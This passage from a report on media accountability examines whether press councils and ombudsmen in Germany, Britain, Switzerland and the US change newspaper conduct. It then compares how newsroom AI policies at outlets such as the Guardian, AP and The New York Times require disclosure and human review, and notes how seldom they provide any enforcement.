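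The publisher of krone.at, the website of the *Kronen Zeitung*, has not accepted the council's arbitration. Readers sent the council notices about a krone.at report that described a man's sexual abuse of his partner's 17-year-old daughter in terms of "spring fever". The paper deleted the phrase on the day of publication, and a senior editor answered questions at the hearing, but the council still found a breach. Even an outlet that has not accepted arbitration may therefore take the council's rulings seriously enough to attend a hearing.

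The same report describes a 2025 case in which the newspaper *Kurier* published an interview with Clint Eastwood that a freelancer had assembled from his old quotations. The paper's lawyer argued that nobody could have expected this of an experienced journalist. The council replied that the paper is responsible for its freelancers' work, because otherwise any outlet could shift the blame to them. The editor-in-chief had already announced that *Kurier* would no longer work with the freelancer, a much harsher consequence than anything the council could impose.

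#### Switzerland: a council with too many complaints

The Schweizer Presserat, the Swiss press council, received 178 complaints in 2025, close to its record of 181, and had 162 pending at the end of the year. Cases now take an average of a year and a half. The council decided 80 cases during the year, upholding 20 complaints wholly or partly, rejecting 25 and declining to consider 35, mostly because they were obviously unfounded. Outlets published summaries of 18 of the 20 rulings against them. *Basel Aktuell* did not publish one even after two requests, and neither did *24 heures*.

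When a ruling comes 18 months after a reader complains about a news story, the newsroom has long since moved on, and the reporter, who may have changed jobs, learns less from it. To reduce its load, the council has made it harder to complain. Until 2025, a private person's first two complaints in a year were free. Since January 2026, the first has cost 100 francs, the second 200, the third 500 and any further one 1,000. People not directly affected by an article now have 20 days to complain instead of three months.

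### Has IPSO ever fined a newspaper?

IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but it has never done so and has never opened the standards investigation that would have to come first, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026). It also cannot require a publisher to apologize. The panel has a stake in the argument because it exists to approve press regulators under a royal charter that followed the Leveson inquiry into press misconduct, and IPSO, which replaced the discredited Press Complaints Commission, has never sought its approval. However, whether IPSO has issued a fine is a matter of record.

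IPSO had at least one case that might have called for an investigation. In 2024 the *Jewish Chronicle* ran a freelancer's series of articles about the war in Gaza that raised concerns. Press Gazette reported that IPSO said it had worked closely with the paper in the first half of 2025. A regulator can reasonably argue that cooperation gets a newsroom to change its procedures faster than an investigation would. Its critics can reply that IPSO has not fined a publisher in more than a decade. The possibility of a fine can deter publishers if they believe IPSO would impose one, but after so many years it is difficult to see why a British editor would believe that.

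IPSO says that 68% of its investigations in 2025 had a favorable outcome for complainants. The Press Recognition Panel calculates that upheld complaints and settlements together make up less than 4% of all complaints recorded. Both figures can be correct, because the first covers only complaints that IPSO investigated, while the second also covers those it did not, including some from people who had misunderstood what IPSO does or simply disliked an article. In *Untrusted and unaccountable*, written for Hacked Off, a campaign group that wants tougher regulation, Sparkes and Chivers (2026) put the number of complaints dismissed at the first stage at 3,785. More importantly, they point out that IPSO does not publish its reasons for these dismissals, so nobody outside can check how many complaints deserved to fail.

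The number of investigations is also hard to compare from year to year. IPSO investigated 555 complaints in 2025, up from 307 in 2024, according to *IPSO Annual Report*. But the 2025 figure included 191 complaints in a category called "not lead", which earlier totals had left out. Without them the number was 364, the same as in 2023.

Settlements also make IPSO hard to compare with the German council. When a British publisher corrects an article and settles with the complainant, the case closes without a finding on whether the article broke the code. A German newsroom that corrects a small error in time escapes a sanction, but the committee still records the complaint as justified. The same mistake and correction can therefore count as a breach in Germany but not in Britain.

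### What a rising total can mean

The German Press Council's reprimands rose from 28 in 2018 to 86 in 2024. In 2025 there were more than 100, according to taz, and the council's *Einladung zur Vorstellung unseres Jahresberichts* (2026) confirms a new record. More complaints or stricter judging could explain the rise even if German journalism has not become worse, so both need checking.

Extra complaints explain little of the rise in reprimands. Between 2018 and 2024, complaints grew only from 2,038 to 2,215, and the number of cases in committee fell from 606 to 559. The committees issued reprimands in about one case in 22 in 2018 and about one in six or seven in 2024. The number of committee cases is also only loosely connected to the number of complaints. In 2020, complaints almost doubled, to 4,085, while committee cases rose only from 484 to 530.

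Worse conduct, stricter judges and complainants who have become better at spotting serious cases all remain possible explanations. The published totals are not enough to tell them apart. One test could be to give today's committee members a sample of cases from 2018, with the dates removed, and see whether they issue more reprimands than their predecessors did.

A few events can also change the total substantially. In 2024 six outlets were reprimanded for the same error, accounting for 7% of the year's reprimands. They reported that a Munich court had already classified the climate group Letzte Generation as a criminal organization, when the court had only found grounds for an initial suspicion. The committees issued 19 reprimands in March 2026 and, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026), 18 in June. At that rate the 2026 total would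 be well below 2025's, which might reflect better journalism or only less coverage of the Middle East.

Falling totals are also hard to interpret. German complaints about articles that named a suspect's origin dropped from 22 in 2023 to nine in 2024, but the committees still found a breach in six of the eleven cases they decided. In Switzerland, the new fees and shorter deadline will probably reduce complaints in 2026 even if newspapers' conduct doesn't change. The council's new rules (Schweizer Presserat, *Geschäftsreglement*, 2025) also treat quarrelsome, plainly unreasonable or indecent submissions as never having been made, which may remove them from the statistics.

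Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Austria and Switzerland each have about nine million people, but Austria's council handled 503 cases in 2025 while Switzerland's received 178 complaints. Austria's total was up from 426 in 2024, according to Österreichischer Presserat's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*. The gap between the two countries does not show that Austrian newspapers are less ethical, since an Austrian reader need only send a notice, whereas the Swiss procedure expects a reasoned complaint.

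Complaint totals do not include some of a council's work. IPSO runs a 24-hour helpline and circulates privacy notices, which tell newsrooms that someone does not want reporters to approach them or that a funeral is private. IPSO says that media organizations widely respect these notices, including broadcasters it does not regulate. If that is true, the notices lower the complaint total by preventing intrusions that would otherwise have led to complaints.

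Serbia's Press Council handles complaints, but it also has monitors who read the newspapers. Its *Results of the Work of the Complaints Commission* (2026) reports that between July and December 2025 the monitors found 7,346 breaches of the Serbian code in 4,506 articles in nine national papers, or more than four breaches per paper per day. Complaints alone would not reveal this many breaches, since few readers would write in several times a day.

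The results of monitoring still depend on how strictly the monitors interpret the code. But if they read the same newspapers by the same standard every six months, a change in the count would be some evidence of a change in conduct, unlike a change in the number of complaints. The method is best suited to breaches visible on the page, such as naming a victim or declaring a suspect guilty in a headline. It would not catch a missing AI label on an accurate article.

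## Have press councils and ombudsmen changed how newspapers behave?

Press councils can change what a newspaper does in a particular case, such as by calling photographers off a family or getting an editor to take down a picture. There is much less evidence that a ruling makes the newspaper behave better next time. Britain's council twice reassured the public about a practice that turned out to be widespread and criminal. Ombudsmen work inside the newsroom and can question reporters directly, but their employers can abolish the post.

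### Phone hacking and the Press Complaints Commission

In 1993, long before the phone-hacking scandal, the editors who wrote the British newspaper industry's code banned eavesdropping on phone calls except in the public interest. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC), a voluntary council set up in 1991, told members of parliament in 2003 that it had learned of only one breach since the ban, in 1996. It said this "clearly shows how the Code can change newspaper behaviour", according to *The Press Complaints Commission and its effectiveness* (2012), a chapter in the report of the Leveson Inquiry, the public inquiry that followed the scandal.

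The Press Complaints Commission acted almost entirely on complaints from the people affected, and people whose voicemail a reporter has listened to usually don't know it happened. The commission would have received few complaints whether reporters obeyed the rule against listening to voicemail or ignored it, so a low number of complaints was not evidence that they obeyed it.

In 2006 police arrested Clive Goodman, who covered the royal family for the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator, for phone hacking. After their convictions, the PCC asked editors how they would prevent another such case, but it did not try to find out whether anyone else had hacked phones. At the *News of the World*, it questioned Colin Myler, who had been editor for a few weeks and had previously worked in New York. It did not question his predecessor, Andy Coulson, on the grounds that he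 had resigned and no longer answered to the PCC, although one of its officials had recommended interviewing him. The PCC's 2007 report found no evidence of a conspiracy beyond the two men, even though the judge who sentenced them had mentioned Mulcaire's dealings with others at the paper.

In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World*'s publisher had quietly paid large sums to settle hacking cases. By then an email had also surfaced containing the transcript of a hacked message and marked "for Neville", which suggested that someone other than Goodman was meant to read it. The PCC wrote to Myler twice and asked for no documents. Its second report found nothing to suggest that the paper had misled it, and said the *Guardian*'s stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing". Alan Rusbridger, the *Guardian*'s editor, resigned in protest from the committee that wrote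 the code. The PCC withdrew the report in July 2011, when the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked a murdered teenager's phone.

The PCC's defenders excused it on the grounds that it could not compel anyone to produce evidence, but it could have asked for documents and told the public if the paper refused. It was equally passive when the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, published a table of newspapers that had probably bought illegally obtained personal information. The PCC's chair, Sir Christopher Meyer, did not ask the editors of the papers near the top to explain themselves, because he wanted proof against individual journalists first.

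The two hacking reports probably did more harm than publishing nothing would have. In November 2007 Meyer wrote to the head of the industry's funding body that the first one had gone down well, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall". David Cameron, who later became prime minister, testified that he had relied partly on the PCC's reports when he hired Coulson. Politicians could reasonably assume that a competent body had investigated and found nothing. An organization that announces it has reviewed its own use of AI can create the same false reassurance if it only asked managers whether there were any problems.

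### What did a critical ruling cost an editor?

The PCC's main sanction was to make a paper print the ruling against it. Meyer argued that no editor wanted such a blemish, and Tim Toulmin, a former PCC director, described editors' "howls of pain" at public criticism. Lionel Barber, editor of the *Financial Times*, thought prominent corrections were a real deterrent, though he also wanted the power to fine.

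The Leveson Inquiry accepted that editors disliked criticism but found no evidence that it had any lasting effect on conduct. Newspapers did not lose readers over it, and it did not seem to harm careers. In 1995 the PCC criticized Piers Morgan, then editor of the *News of the World*, over photographs of Countess Spencer at a private clinic, and the paper's owner, Rupert Murdoch, rebuked him in public. According to Morgan, Murdoch later apologized to him for the rebuke, though Murdoch did not recall putting it that way. When Meyer attacked Peter Hill, editor of the *Daily Express*, for the paper's coverage of the missing child Madeleine McCann, the paper's owner consoled Hill by phone for two hours that night.

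Publishers had also written the code into journalists' contracts, so that they could dismiss a reporter for a serious breach. The Inquiry heard of one such case, at the *Daily Mirror*, where the company dismissed two financial columnists. Courts later convicted both men of crimes, so the company would surely have dismissed them even without the code. It also acted on its own investigation, not the PCC's.

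The government set up the Inquiry because something had gone badly wrong, and the Inquiry relied on testimony and well-known cases, so it could not measure how many intrusions the code had prevented. An editor who dropped a story because of the code would have had no reason to appear. But the PCC and the publishers had every incentive to show that the rulings were a serious deterrent, and the examples they gave were weak.

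#### Leaving the council

Any publisher could leave the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). Baroness Buscombe, who chaired it from 2009, testified that three editors had threatened to do so after critical rulings. The editors disputed this, and none of them left. But everyone involved knew that losing a major newspaper group would badly damage the PCC, which gave it a reason to be lenient.

In January 2011 Northern & Shell, publisher of the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine, stopped contributing money to the PCC system, and the industry's funding body, PressBoF, excluded its titles. This was the second such break since 2008 (PressBoF, 2011). Accounts of the company's reasons differ, though they could all be true. *PCC budget not hit by Northern & Shell* (Slattery, 2011) reported that, according to the PCC, the company had said the decision was about money. The owner, Richard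 Desmond, told the Inquiry that he had lost confidence in the PCC's independence, and the company's witnesses also mentioned Meyer's attack on Hill. In 2009 the PCC had found 52 breaches at the *Express* titles that needed a remedy, but after the 2011 break people with complaints against those titles had no council to go to.

Later in the month that it left the press council, the *Express* corrected an inaccurate report about people on incapacity benefit after a complaint from a fact-checking group, according to Full Fact's *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011). One correction proves little, but it suggests that newspapers would have made some of the corrections that councils take credit for even without a council.

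Leveson (2012), in *Lord Justice Leveson's statement on the publication of his report*, said that almost everyone accepted that the PCC had failed, but that no witness had wanted the government to regulate the press. He recommended a new independent regulator. Publishers instead created IPSO, which Street, Harker and Cross, in *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry’s Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full?*, describe as a modified form of the PCC. IPSO has never used its power to fine, which the PCC lacked.

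### Councils that closed

American journalists tried a national council in 1973, when the Nixon administration was attacking the press. Anyone who complained to the National News Council had to promise not to sue, and newspapers did not have to print its findings. *The New York Times* refused to cooperate, saying the council would encourage "an atmosphere of regulation", and the broadcaster ABC refused too. According to Time's *Watchdog Without a Bite*, the *Times*'s opposition doomed the council from the start.

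The National News Council upheld only 82 of the 242 complaints it evaluated, according to the press magazine AJR. When it closed in 1984, its last president, Richard Salant, said that the public did not seem to know it existed and that the press did not find it useful. *The Legitimacy and Moral Authority of the National News Council (USA)* argues that the council probably did more to entrench the accepted principles of American journalism than to test or change them, and criticizes it for letting its media members dominate.

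The Minnesota News Council lasted much longer, 40 years, and most newspapers in the state supported it. It closed in 2011 because complaints and corporate donations had dropped. Its president, Tony Carideo, told the Associated Press (2011) that people who disliked a story could now respond at once in online comments, by email or on Twitter. Washington State's council, the last one active in the United States, closed in 2014 when its founder retired and its board decided it needed "a complete reinvention", according to Poynter (2014). In Canada, the newspaper chain Sun Media left the Ontario Press Council in 2011, and Manitoba's council closed after years of receiving two or three complaints annually, according to iMediaEthics' *Another Press Council Bites the Dust?*.

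The closure of Minnesota's press council in 2011 would make a good natural experiment. If the council had been restraining the state's newspapers, errors, lawsuits or intrusions should have increased afterward compared with neighboring states. Without such a comparison, the closures show only that councils need money and publishers' cooperation, and can lose both.

### Bild and the same rule, again and again

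The German Press Council has retained its members better than the PCC did. If its reprimands deter anyone, the effect should be visible at *Bild*, the tabloid that has received the most. *Bild*'s publisher, Axel Springer, has signed the commitment to the press code, takes part in the council's proceedings and prints its reprimands. Lutz Tillmanns, then the council's managing director, gave Hemmelmann (2014) a fairly generous account of the paper in *„Unsere Kritik wird nicht ignoriert“*. He said that *Bild* tested the limits, but that it had started to attach the council's criticism to the online articles concerned and that it removed photographs the council had reprimanded.

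More than a decade later the paper is still breaking one of the code's clearest rules, on protecting the identity of victims:

- In June 2025 the council reprimanded *Bild* for an unblurred photograph of a two-year-old boy whom an attacker had stabbed to death in Aschaffenburg. The paper had placed it next to a picture of the attacker, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Berichte über Messerangriff von Aschaffenburg* (2025).
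- In September 2025 its website received a reprimand for an identifiable photograph of a man killed by a crocodile, along with a video of the animal dragging his body. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Vorverurteilungen und Diskriminierungen* (2025) notes that the editors had not shown that his relatives consented.
- In January 2026 the website received another for a photograph of a dead firefighter. The fire brigade had published a picture of him too, but the council did not take that as his family's consent, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Verstöße gegen Persönlichkeitsschutz* (2026).
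- In June 2026 came a fourth, for unblurred pictures of a woman accused of killing her former partner and of the man himself.

In the last case, the website published the article on November 8, 2025, less than six weeks after the council announced the crocodile reprimand and about four months after the Aschaffenburg one. The editors therefore knew how the council applied the rule, which is also too specific for anyone to have plausibly misunderstood it.

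The repeated breaches go beyond photographs, as in the al-Sharif article. Deutscher Presserat's *Presserat spricht weitere Rüge aus* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the council reprimanded the website for the headline "More than 100,000 violent crimes by Afghans", when the article made clear that the figure was for suspected crimes. taz reported that five of the 19 reprimands from the council's main meetings that month concerned *Bild*.

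*Bild* publishes so much about crime and accidents that it has more chances than most papers to break this rule, and nobody knows how many other photographs its editors blurred because of the code. A fair test would track the share of its crime stories that identify a victim each year. Still, the paper has a clear incentive to show victims' faces, because they attract readers on the day of publication, while a reprimand comes months later, when interest in the story has faded, and requires only a short notice.

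The notice may not reach many people. Mey (2026) argues in *„Digitale Leichen“* that publicity is the council's most important weapon, but that its own rules mean hardly anyone learns of online reprimands. A note attached to an old web page reaches only the few people who still open it. Some papers don't publish a notice at all. In August 2026 the *Berliner Zeitung* received its fifth reprimand of the year, for presenting a three-year-old quotation from a Russian army spokesman as new. Martens (2026) reports in *„Besonders dreist“* that it had neither published nor commented on any of the five.

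The council's spokesman, Moritz Döbler, says in the interview *Presserat-Sprecher Döbler* that publishers take reprimands very seriously. Many probably do, since most reprimands appear in print and most publications do not receive as many as *Bild*. Tillmanns offered a different defense, that readers would eventually abandon papers that kept breaking the rules. Losing readers would be a much stronger sanction than a printed notice, but he gave no evidence that this would happen, and the British experience suggests otherwise.

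### What journalists think influences them

Between 2010 and 2013, the research project Media Accountability and Transparency in Europe (MediaAcT) surveyed 1,762 journalists online in 14 countries. Twelve of the countries were European, including Finland, Estonia, Spain and Romania, and the other two were Jordan and Tunisia. *How effective is media self-regulation?* (Fengler, Eberwein and colleagues, 2015) presents the main results.

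In almost all of the countries, journalists named their own newsroom's guidelines and media law as the strongest influences. Press councils and press codes ranked considerably lower. Ombudsmen, trade journals and criticism in other media had rather little influence in most countries, and outside critics such as campaign groups and academics had even less. MediaAcT attributes the ranking to what can hurt a journalist's career. An employer can dismiss her and a court can order her to pay damages, but a press council can only embarrass her paper.

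The results may understate what a good council can do, because only seven of the 14 countries had a council. Spanish or Polish journalists who gave councils a low rating were judging something their country lacked. But ratings were also mediocre in some countries with a council. British journalists, surveyed around the time of the hacking scandal, were the most likely to agree that self-regulation needs more sanctions to be effective. British publishers' representatives strongly opposed any role for the state, and the industry's defenders claimed that the existing arrangements worked well.

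Colleagues might be expected to do some of the work that councils cannot, since they sit near enough to notice. Only a third of the journalists said they often criticized their colleagues. In Finland and Switzerland they did so more often, and journalists there were also the most supportive of almost every form of self-regulation, including the press council. MediaAcT suggests several reasons. Both countries have a relatively wealthy press that receives state support, Finnish newsrooms are informal, and with only 8,000 or 9,000 journalists each, word gets around. Germany and Britain have 50,000 to 70,000. A comparison of two unusual countries with twelve others cannot say which of these reasons matters most, and it is also possible that journalists in a healthy profession simply think well of its institutions. (A separate review of 16 countries by the Ethical Journalism Network singled out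 another small, rich country, Norway, as the model, according to Chernow (2015), in *The Trust Factor*.)

Journalists in the survey rated all the instruments as more influential if their newsroom praised them for upholding standards under difficult circumstances, and if a supervisor called them in when a reader challenged their work. This fits Boeyink's studies of newsroom codes. Freelancers were the least supportive group, which should concern newspapers that rely on them, since freelancers rarely have a supervisor in the building.

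These findings are journalists' opinions about what influences them, and people are not always good judges of that. A reporter may credit her newsroom's guidelines for habits she learned in journalism school, and the respondents rated education above every form of self-regulation. The ranking is still mildly encouraging for AI. The rules that newsrooms are now writing are the kind journalists say they take most seriously, because the person enforcing them also decides who keeps a job.

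### Ombudsmen and the employers who pay them

When a reader complains that a story misquoted him, an ombudsman can ask to see the reporter's notes, question the editor who approved the story, and publish the answer in the same newspaper. A press council generally has to rely on letters from the newspaper's lawyers or managing editor. The PCC had the power to hold oral hearings but never did. An ombudsman can also take up a problem that nobody has complained about. Access to the newsroom makes an ombudsman potentially more useful than a council for overseeing AI use, because someone inside the newspaper can find out by asking whether a chatbot wrote the first draft.

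An ombudsman cannot order anyone at a newspaper to change anything. *The Washington Post* created the position in 1970 and hired ombudsmen on fixed-term contracts so that an editor could not dismiss them for a harsh column. The best-known test came in 1981, when the paper learned that Janet Cooke had invented the eight-year-old heroin addict in a story that had just won a Pulitzer Prize. The ombudsman, Bill Green, published a long and unflattering account of how the story had got past her editors, but he had not discovered the fabrication. It came to light because other news organizations noticed that Cooke had lied about her education.

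*The New York Times* resisted having a public editor for decades and appointed its first only in 2003, after a reporter, Jayson Blair, had fabricated and plagiarized dozens of stories. Perhaps the clearest evidence that the post made a difference is the paper's policy on anonymous sources. Margaret Sullivan, public editor from 2012 to 2016, repeatedly criticized the paper's reliance on them, and in March 2016 the editors tightened the rules, requiring a senior editor's approval for the most prominent uses. But by then two front-page stories based on anonymous sources had gone badly wrong, so the editors might have acted without her, and it is hard to say how much her columns contributed.

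The *Post* ended the role in 2013 and handed readers' complaints to a reader representative on its staff. The *Times* abolished its public editor in 2017, and its publisher argued that readers and followers on social media had become the modern watchdog. Carideo gave the same reason for the decline of the Minnesota council, but it is less convincing for an ombudsman. Online critics are good at spotting a wrong date or a doctored picture, but they cannot ask a reporter for her notes, and the paper does not have to answer them.

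Both abolitions also show why a public editor is a weak constraint on a newspaper's management. Public editors are most valuable when criticizing management's decisions, but management decides whether to appoint another one. *News Council's demise is bad news for all who value the truth* (2011), in the Minneapolis Star Tribune, already lamented the loss of readers' representatives as well as the council. AI sharpens the conflict, because owners who hope to save money with it would be paying someone to report on whether it was going well.

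There is little evidence on whether ombudsmen change conduct. Research has tended to use the data that are easiest to collect. Pritchard (1993), for example, studied journalists' attitudes, which are only indirect evidence of behavior, and Nemeth and Sanders (2009) analyzed ombudsmen's columns, which show how an ombudsman criticized the paper but not what the paper did next. As with codes, the papers that paid for an ombudsman were probably more careful to begin with.

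The MediaAcT survey's low rating for ombudsmen is not decisive either. MediaAcT named only four of the 14 countries as having any, so most respondents had probably never worked with one. Respondents did want newspapers to give readers a contact for complaints, but they were much less keen on ombudsmen.

### What defenders can document

The strongest evidence for press councils, though short of proof, is Gerry McCann's testimony to the Leveson Inquiry. McCann, Madeleine's father, whom the British press had treated appallingly, said that photographers were constantly taking pictures of his two younger children, and that this quickly stopped after he contacted the PCC. The PCC did not need to issue a ruling. Buscombe testified that her staff could often stop papers, within hours or minutes, from publishing private information or pictures because they were in constant touch with editors.

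Defenders also say that councils give ordinary people a quick and free remedy. The PCC charged nothing, and most people who accepted a negotiated settlement were satisfied with it. But one woman who kept asking the PCC to rule on her complaint felt pressed to accept an apology on page 31 of the *Daily Mail*. Settled complaints did not count as breaches, and still do not at IPSO. Newspapers also knew how to drag out a case until the complainant gave up. In Switzerland, long delays and new fees mean the remedy is no longer quick or free.

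Councils keep some disputes out of court, which the *Star Tribune* cited in favor of Minnesota's council. This certainly benefits newspapers, but it benefits complainants only if they would not have won more from a judge. The Leveson Inquiry thought that Britain's Press Complaints Commission had come to protect newspapers from privacy suits.

Published corrections are the best-documented benefit of press councils and ombudsmen because anyone can count them. The German council, for example, counts its printed reprimands. How much a correction achieves depends on where it appears. Until 2011 the British code asked only for "due prominence", so the editor who had made the mistake could choose the page.

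The last claim, that editors consult a council's past rulings when they face a hard decision, is plausible but almost undocumented. Buscombe described a managing editor phoning the PCC's director at one o'clock on a Sunday morning to discuss whether to run a story. That shows an editor consulting a trusted person, but it doesn't show whether editors read the rulings. Written guidance has a mixed record. The PCC published a note on reporting mental illness and trained journalists to follow it, and the Inquiry had the impression that offensive language in such stories had since become rare, though it could not be sure why. In 2011 the PCC endorsed a style guide on transgender people that the campaign group Trans Media Watch had written and sent to editors. The group told the Inquiry that the guide's effect had been extremely limited.

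## What do newsroom AI policies require, and who checks?

The journalists in the MediaAcT survey ranked their own newsroom's guidelines well above press councils as an influence on their work, so newsroom AI policies ought to carry some weight. Most of these policies require a person to review whatever AI produces, require newsrooms to tell readers when they have used it, and keep journalists accountable for the result. Few explain how anyone would find out that a reporter had ignored the rules.

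### What the policies have in common

Becker, Simon and Crum (2025), in *Policies in parallel?*, compared 52 AI policies from 12 countries, mainly in Western Europe and North America. They had contacted 207 organizations. Of these, 127 never replied, 11 had no policy, seven were still writing one, and ten had one but would not share it. Some publishers were protecting what they saw as a commercial advantage, and others were afraid of looking amateurish beside their peers. Most of the policies in the sample are therefore ones that publishers were willing to show. (Becker writes for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, whose policy is among the 52, but he did not help to develop it.)

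Becker and colleagues counted what the 52 policies contain:

- 47 call for disclosure, but 39 of those do not specify how the newsroom should tell readers.
- 44 require some human supervision, and 34 require it at all times.
- 45 name permitted uses of AI, and 35 name prohibited ones.
- 33 promise updates, but only two set an interval for them.
- Four mention any way of enforcing the policy or checking compliance.

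An employer can discipline a reporter under her contract whether or not its AI policy mentions discipline, so the researchers go a little too far in calling the vast majority of the policies "essentially toothless" on enforcement. The *Wisconsin State Journal* fired a journalist over a story with an AI-invented source, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews with newsroom leaders. But most policies include no way to find out that someone has broken them, and an employment contract doesn't provide one.

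The sample is also old. Its newest policies date from July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a review of 30 papers from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), similarly finds that newsrooms agree on transparency, supervision and verification, but that few policies put these into concrete terms or set up clear oversight. The review offers little independent confirmation, since it relies partly on the study of 52 policies and Simon belongs to the working group that produced the review.

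CNTI adds that policies concentrate on what AI produces and rarely help staff judge the tools they buy from technology companies. One study in the review examined the terms of service of 16 AI tools and found that most let the developer change the terms without notice, so an editor who approves a tool can later be responsible for its use under different terms.

Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, read the policies of ten European news organizations and found that all ten require human oversight. They write that all ten also require disclosure, but their table records no such requirement for the Dutch news agency ANP. The policies differ on AI-generated articles and images. ANP and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* let AI write articles under human supervision, while the *Financial Times*, *Le Parisien* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* commit to having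 only humans write their articles. The *Financial Times* and the Norwegian tabloid *VG* prohibit photorealistic AI images, which ANP, *Le Parisien* and *Der Spiegel* allow.

Newsrooms probably settled on the same core partly by copying. The head of newsroom AI at *The Wall Street Journal* told CJR that the paper kept a running list of other publishers' policies while it revised its own. Becker and colleagues report that the guidelines of the BBC and Bavaria's public broadcaster inspired many others. A small paper can start from Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), whose opening principle is that journalists remain responsible for everything they publish. Borrowing is a sensible way to start, but it makes a clause in a paper's policy poor evidence that anyone there has thought about how to apply it.

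Commercial publishers wrote more specific policies than publicly funded organizations did. Thirty of the 39 commercial organizations named both permitted and prohibited uses, compared with four of the 13 public ones. The researchers had expected public broadcasters to be stricter.

### Principles, and rules that someone can break

OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, promises that "Journalists remain responsible for every story we publish". This principle makes journalists accountable when a story is wrong, but no particular act by a reporter would violate it.

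The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bars writers at the student newspaper from using AI to draft articles and treats submitting AI-generated text without telling the editors as plagiarism.

If a reporter has a chatbot draft her town council story and files it without a label, she has done nothing wrong by OPB's sentence alone, as long as she stands behind the story. At the *Stanford Daily*, using the chatbot would itself break the rule, so the only possible dispute would be over whether she used it.

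Precise rules also have drawbacks. The *Stanford Daily* also bans AI for editing, including the popular grammar checker Grammarly. Students who have used such programs since school will probably break this rule often, some without thinking. If editors ignore these violations, writers may conclude that the ban on AI drafts is not serious either.

Much of the wording in AI policies falls between these two examples. Bloomberg News's head of editorial standards told CJR that its journalists may not use AI "to write or edit a story from scratch". A reporter could reasonably wonder whether that covers a story she began and a chatbot finished. One of the 52 policies recommends a label when AI "is used as more than a mere aid" and leaves staff to decide when that is. CNTI found policies that allow "appropriate" uses without defining the word. Journalists and editors could similarly disagree about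 what counted as "excessive" retouching of photographs.

### Six organizations' rules

The *Guardian* publishes its AI rules in its *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026). The *Financial Times* keeps much of its guidance internal, but Lohn and Simon quote from it in *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (2025). *The New York Times* has separate rules for staff, which eWeek summarized in *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*, and for freelancers, which Arab News reported in *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) covers the rules at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* covers those at the BBC.

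| Organization | Uses the rules allow | Uses they rule out | Approval or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | AI that enhances journalists' expertise | AI that replaces it | A senior duty editor must approve any significant use |
| *Financial Times* | Summaries, captions, translations and image descriptions | Reporting or writing the journalism itself | A panel reviews new uses |
| *The New York Times* | Staff: brainstorming, research, article summaries, social media posts | Staff: drafting or significantly revising an article. Freelancers: any help with their writing | Staff should use only approved AI models |
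| AP | Early research, translation, transcription, headlines, story summaries | Replacing original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgment | A journalist must review all output |
| BBC | Uses that are clear to the audience | Knowingly and materially misleading the audience | Human oversight and editorial approval |
| *The Stanford Daily* | Searching and some information gathering | Drafting or editing articles | Human editors, whom writers must tell about any AI text |

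The rules in the third column vary more than those in the other columns in how easily a journalist could tell that she had broken one. A staff reporter at *The New York Times* knows whether she had AI draft her article, but it is much harder to say when AI has replaced a *Guardian* journalist's expertise instead of enhancing it. The *Guardian* partly makes up for this by requiring approval, but only for "significant" use, and its section on AI does not define the word, so the journalist decides whether she needs to ask.

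#### Freelancers and bought-in content

The *Guardian*'s code binds casual workers, outside contributors and freelancers as well as staff. So does the *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) of Coda Story, a much smaller international outlet. *The New York Times* is stricter with freelancers than with its own staff. Freelancers may not use AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. The paper reminded them of this in May 2026 after several embarrassments over AI, although a staff bureau chief caused the latest one. It told Futurism that it regularly sends freelancers updated guidance.

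The difference makes some sense, because a newspaper can choose its employees' software and train them to use it but has no control over a freelancer's laptop. That lack of control also makes the ban hard to check. A freelancer who asks a chatbot to tidy one paragraph has broken the rule, but the editor sees only the finished text.

Another gap is content that a newspaper buys ready-made. The *Guardian*'s list of who must follow its code covers people who work for the paper but does not mention news agencies or companies that supply finished pages. Whether a supplier may use AI would then depend on its contract with the newspaper.

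#### Complaints and penalties

*Guardian* readers can complain to the readers' editor, the paper's ombudsman, and appeal to a review panel, and journalists have a duty to cooperate. Most AI policies offer less. But complaints must be based on the code's 16 clauses, and the AI rules are in the accompanying guidance. A reader who objected to an accurate but unlabeled AI-written story might have to argue, under the accuracy clause, that the byline was misleading. The guidance would support that argument, since it entitles readers to expect that the journalist named on an article wrote it.

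Readers also have to suspect something before they can complain. A chatbot at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* has answered seven or eight million questions without prompting a single email, the paper's former head of AI told CJR. He guessed that people use it because it works. That may be right for a chatbot, which readers know they are using, but a lack of complaints about AI text that nobody can recognize doesn't show that the text is sound.

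The *Guardian*'s section on AI does not specify a penalty, though the paper's employment terms require staff to follow the code. The *Stanford Daily* needs no new penalty because it classes undisclosed AI text as plagiarism, which newsrooms already punish. Bloomberg treats plagiarism as grounds for dismissal. Treating violations as an existing offense is probably the simplest way for a newsroom to give its AI rules force, because reporters already know what happens to plagiarists.

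### Who would notice?

Nearly every policy relies on human review, which is mainly a check on accuracy. An editor who reviews the town council story can verify the vote and the spelling of the mayor's name. If both are right, she will approve the story without learning that a chatbot drafted it. A newsroom may therefore truthfully say that a human reviews everything without knowing how often its reporters break its AI rules.

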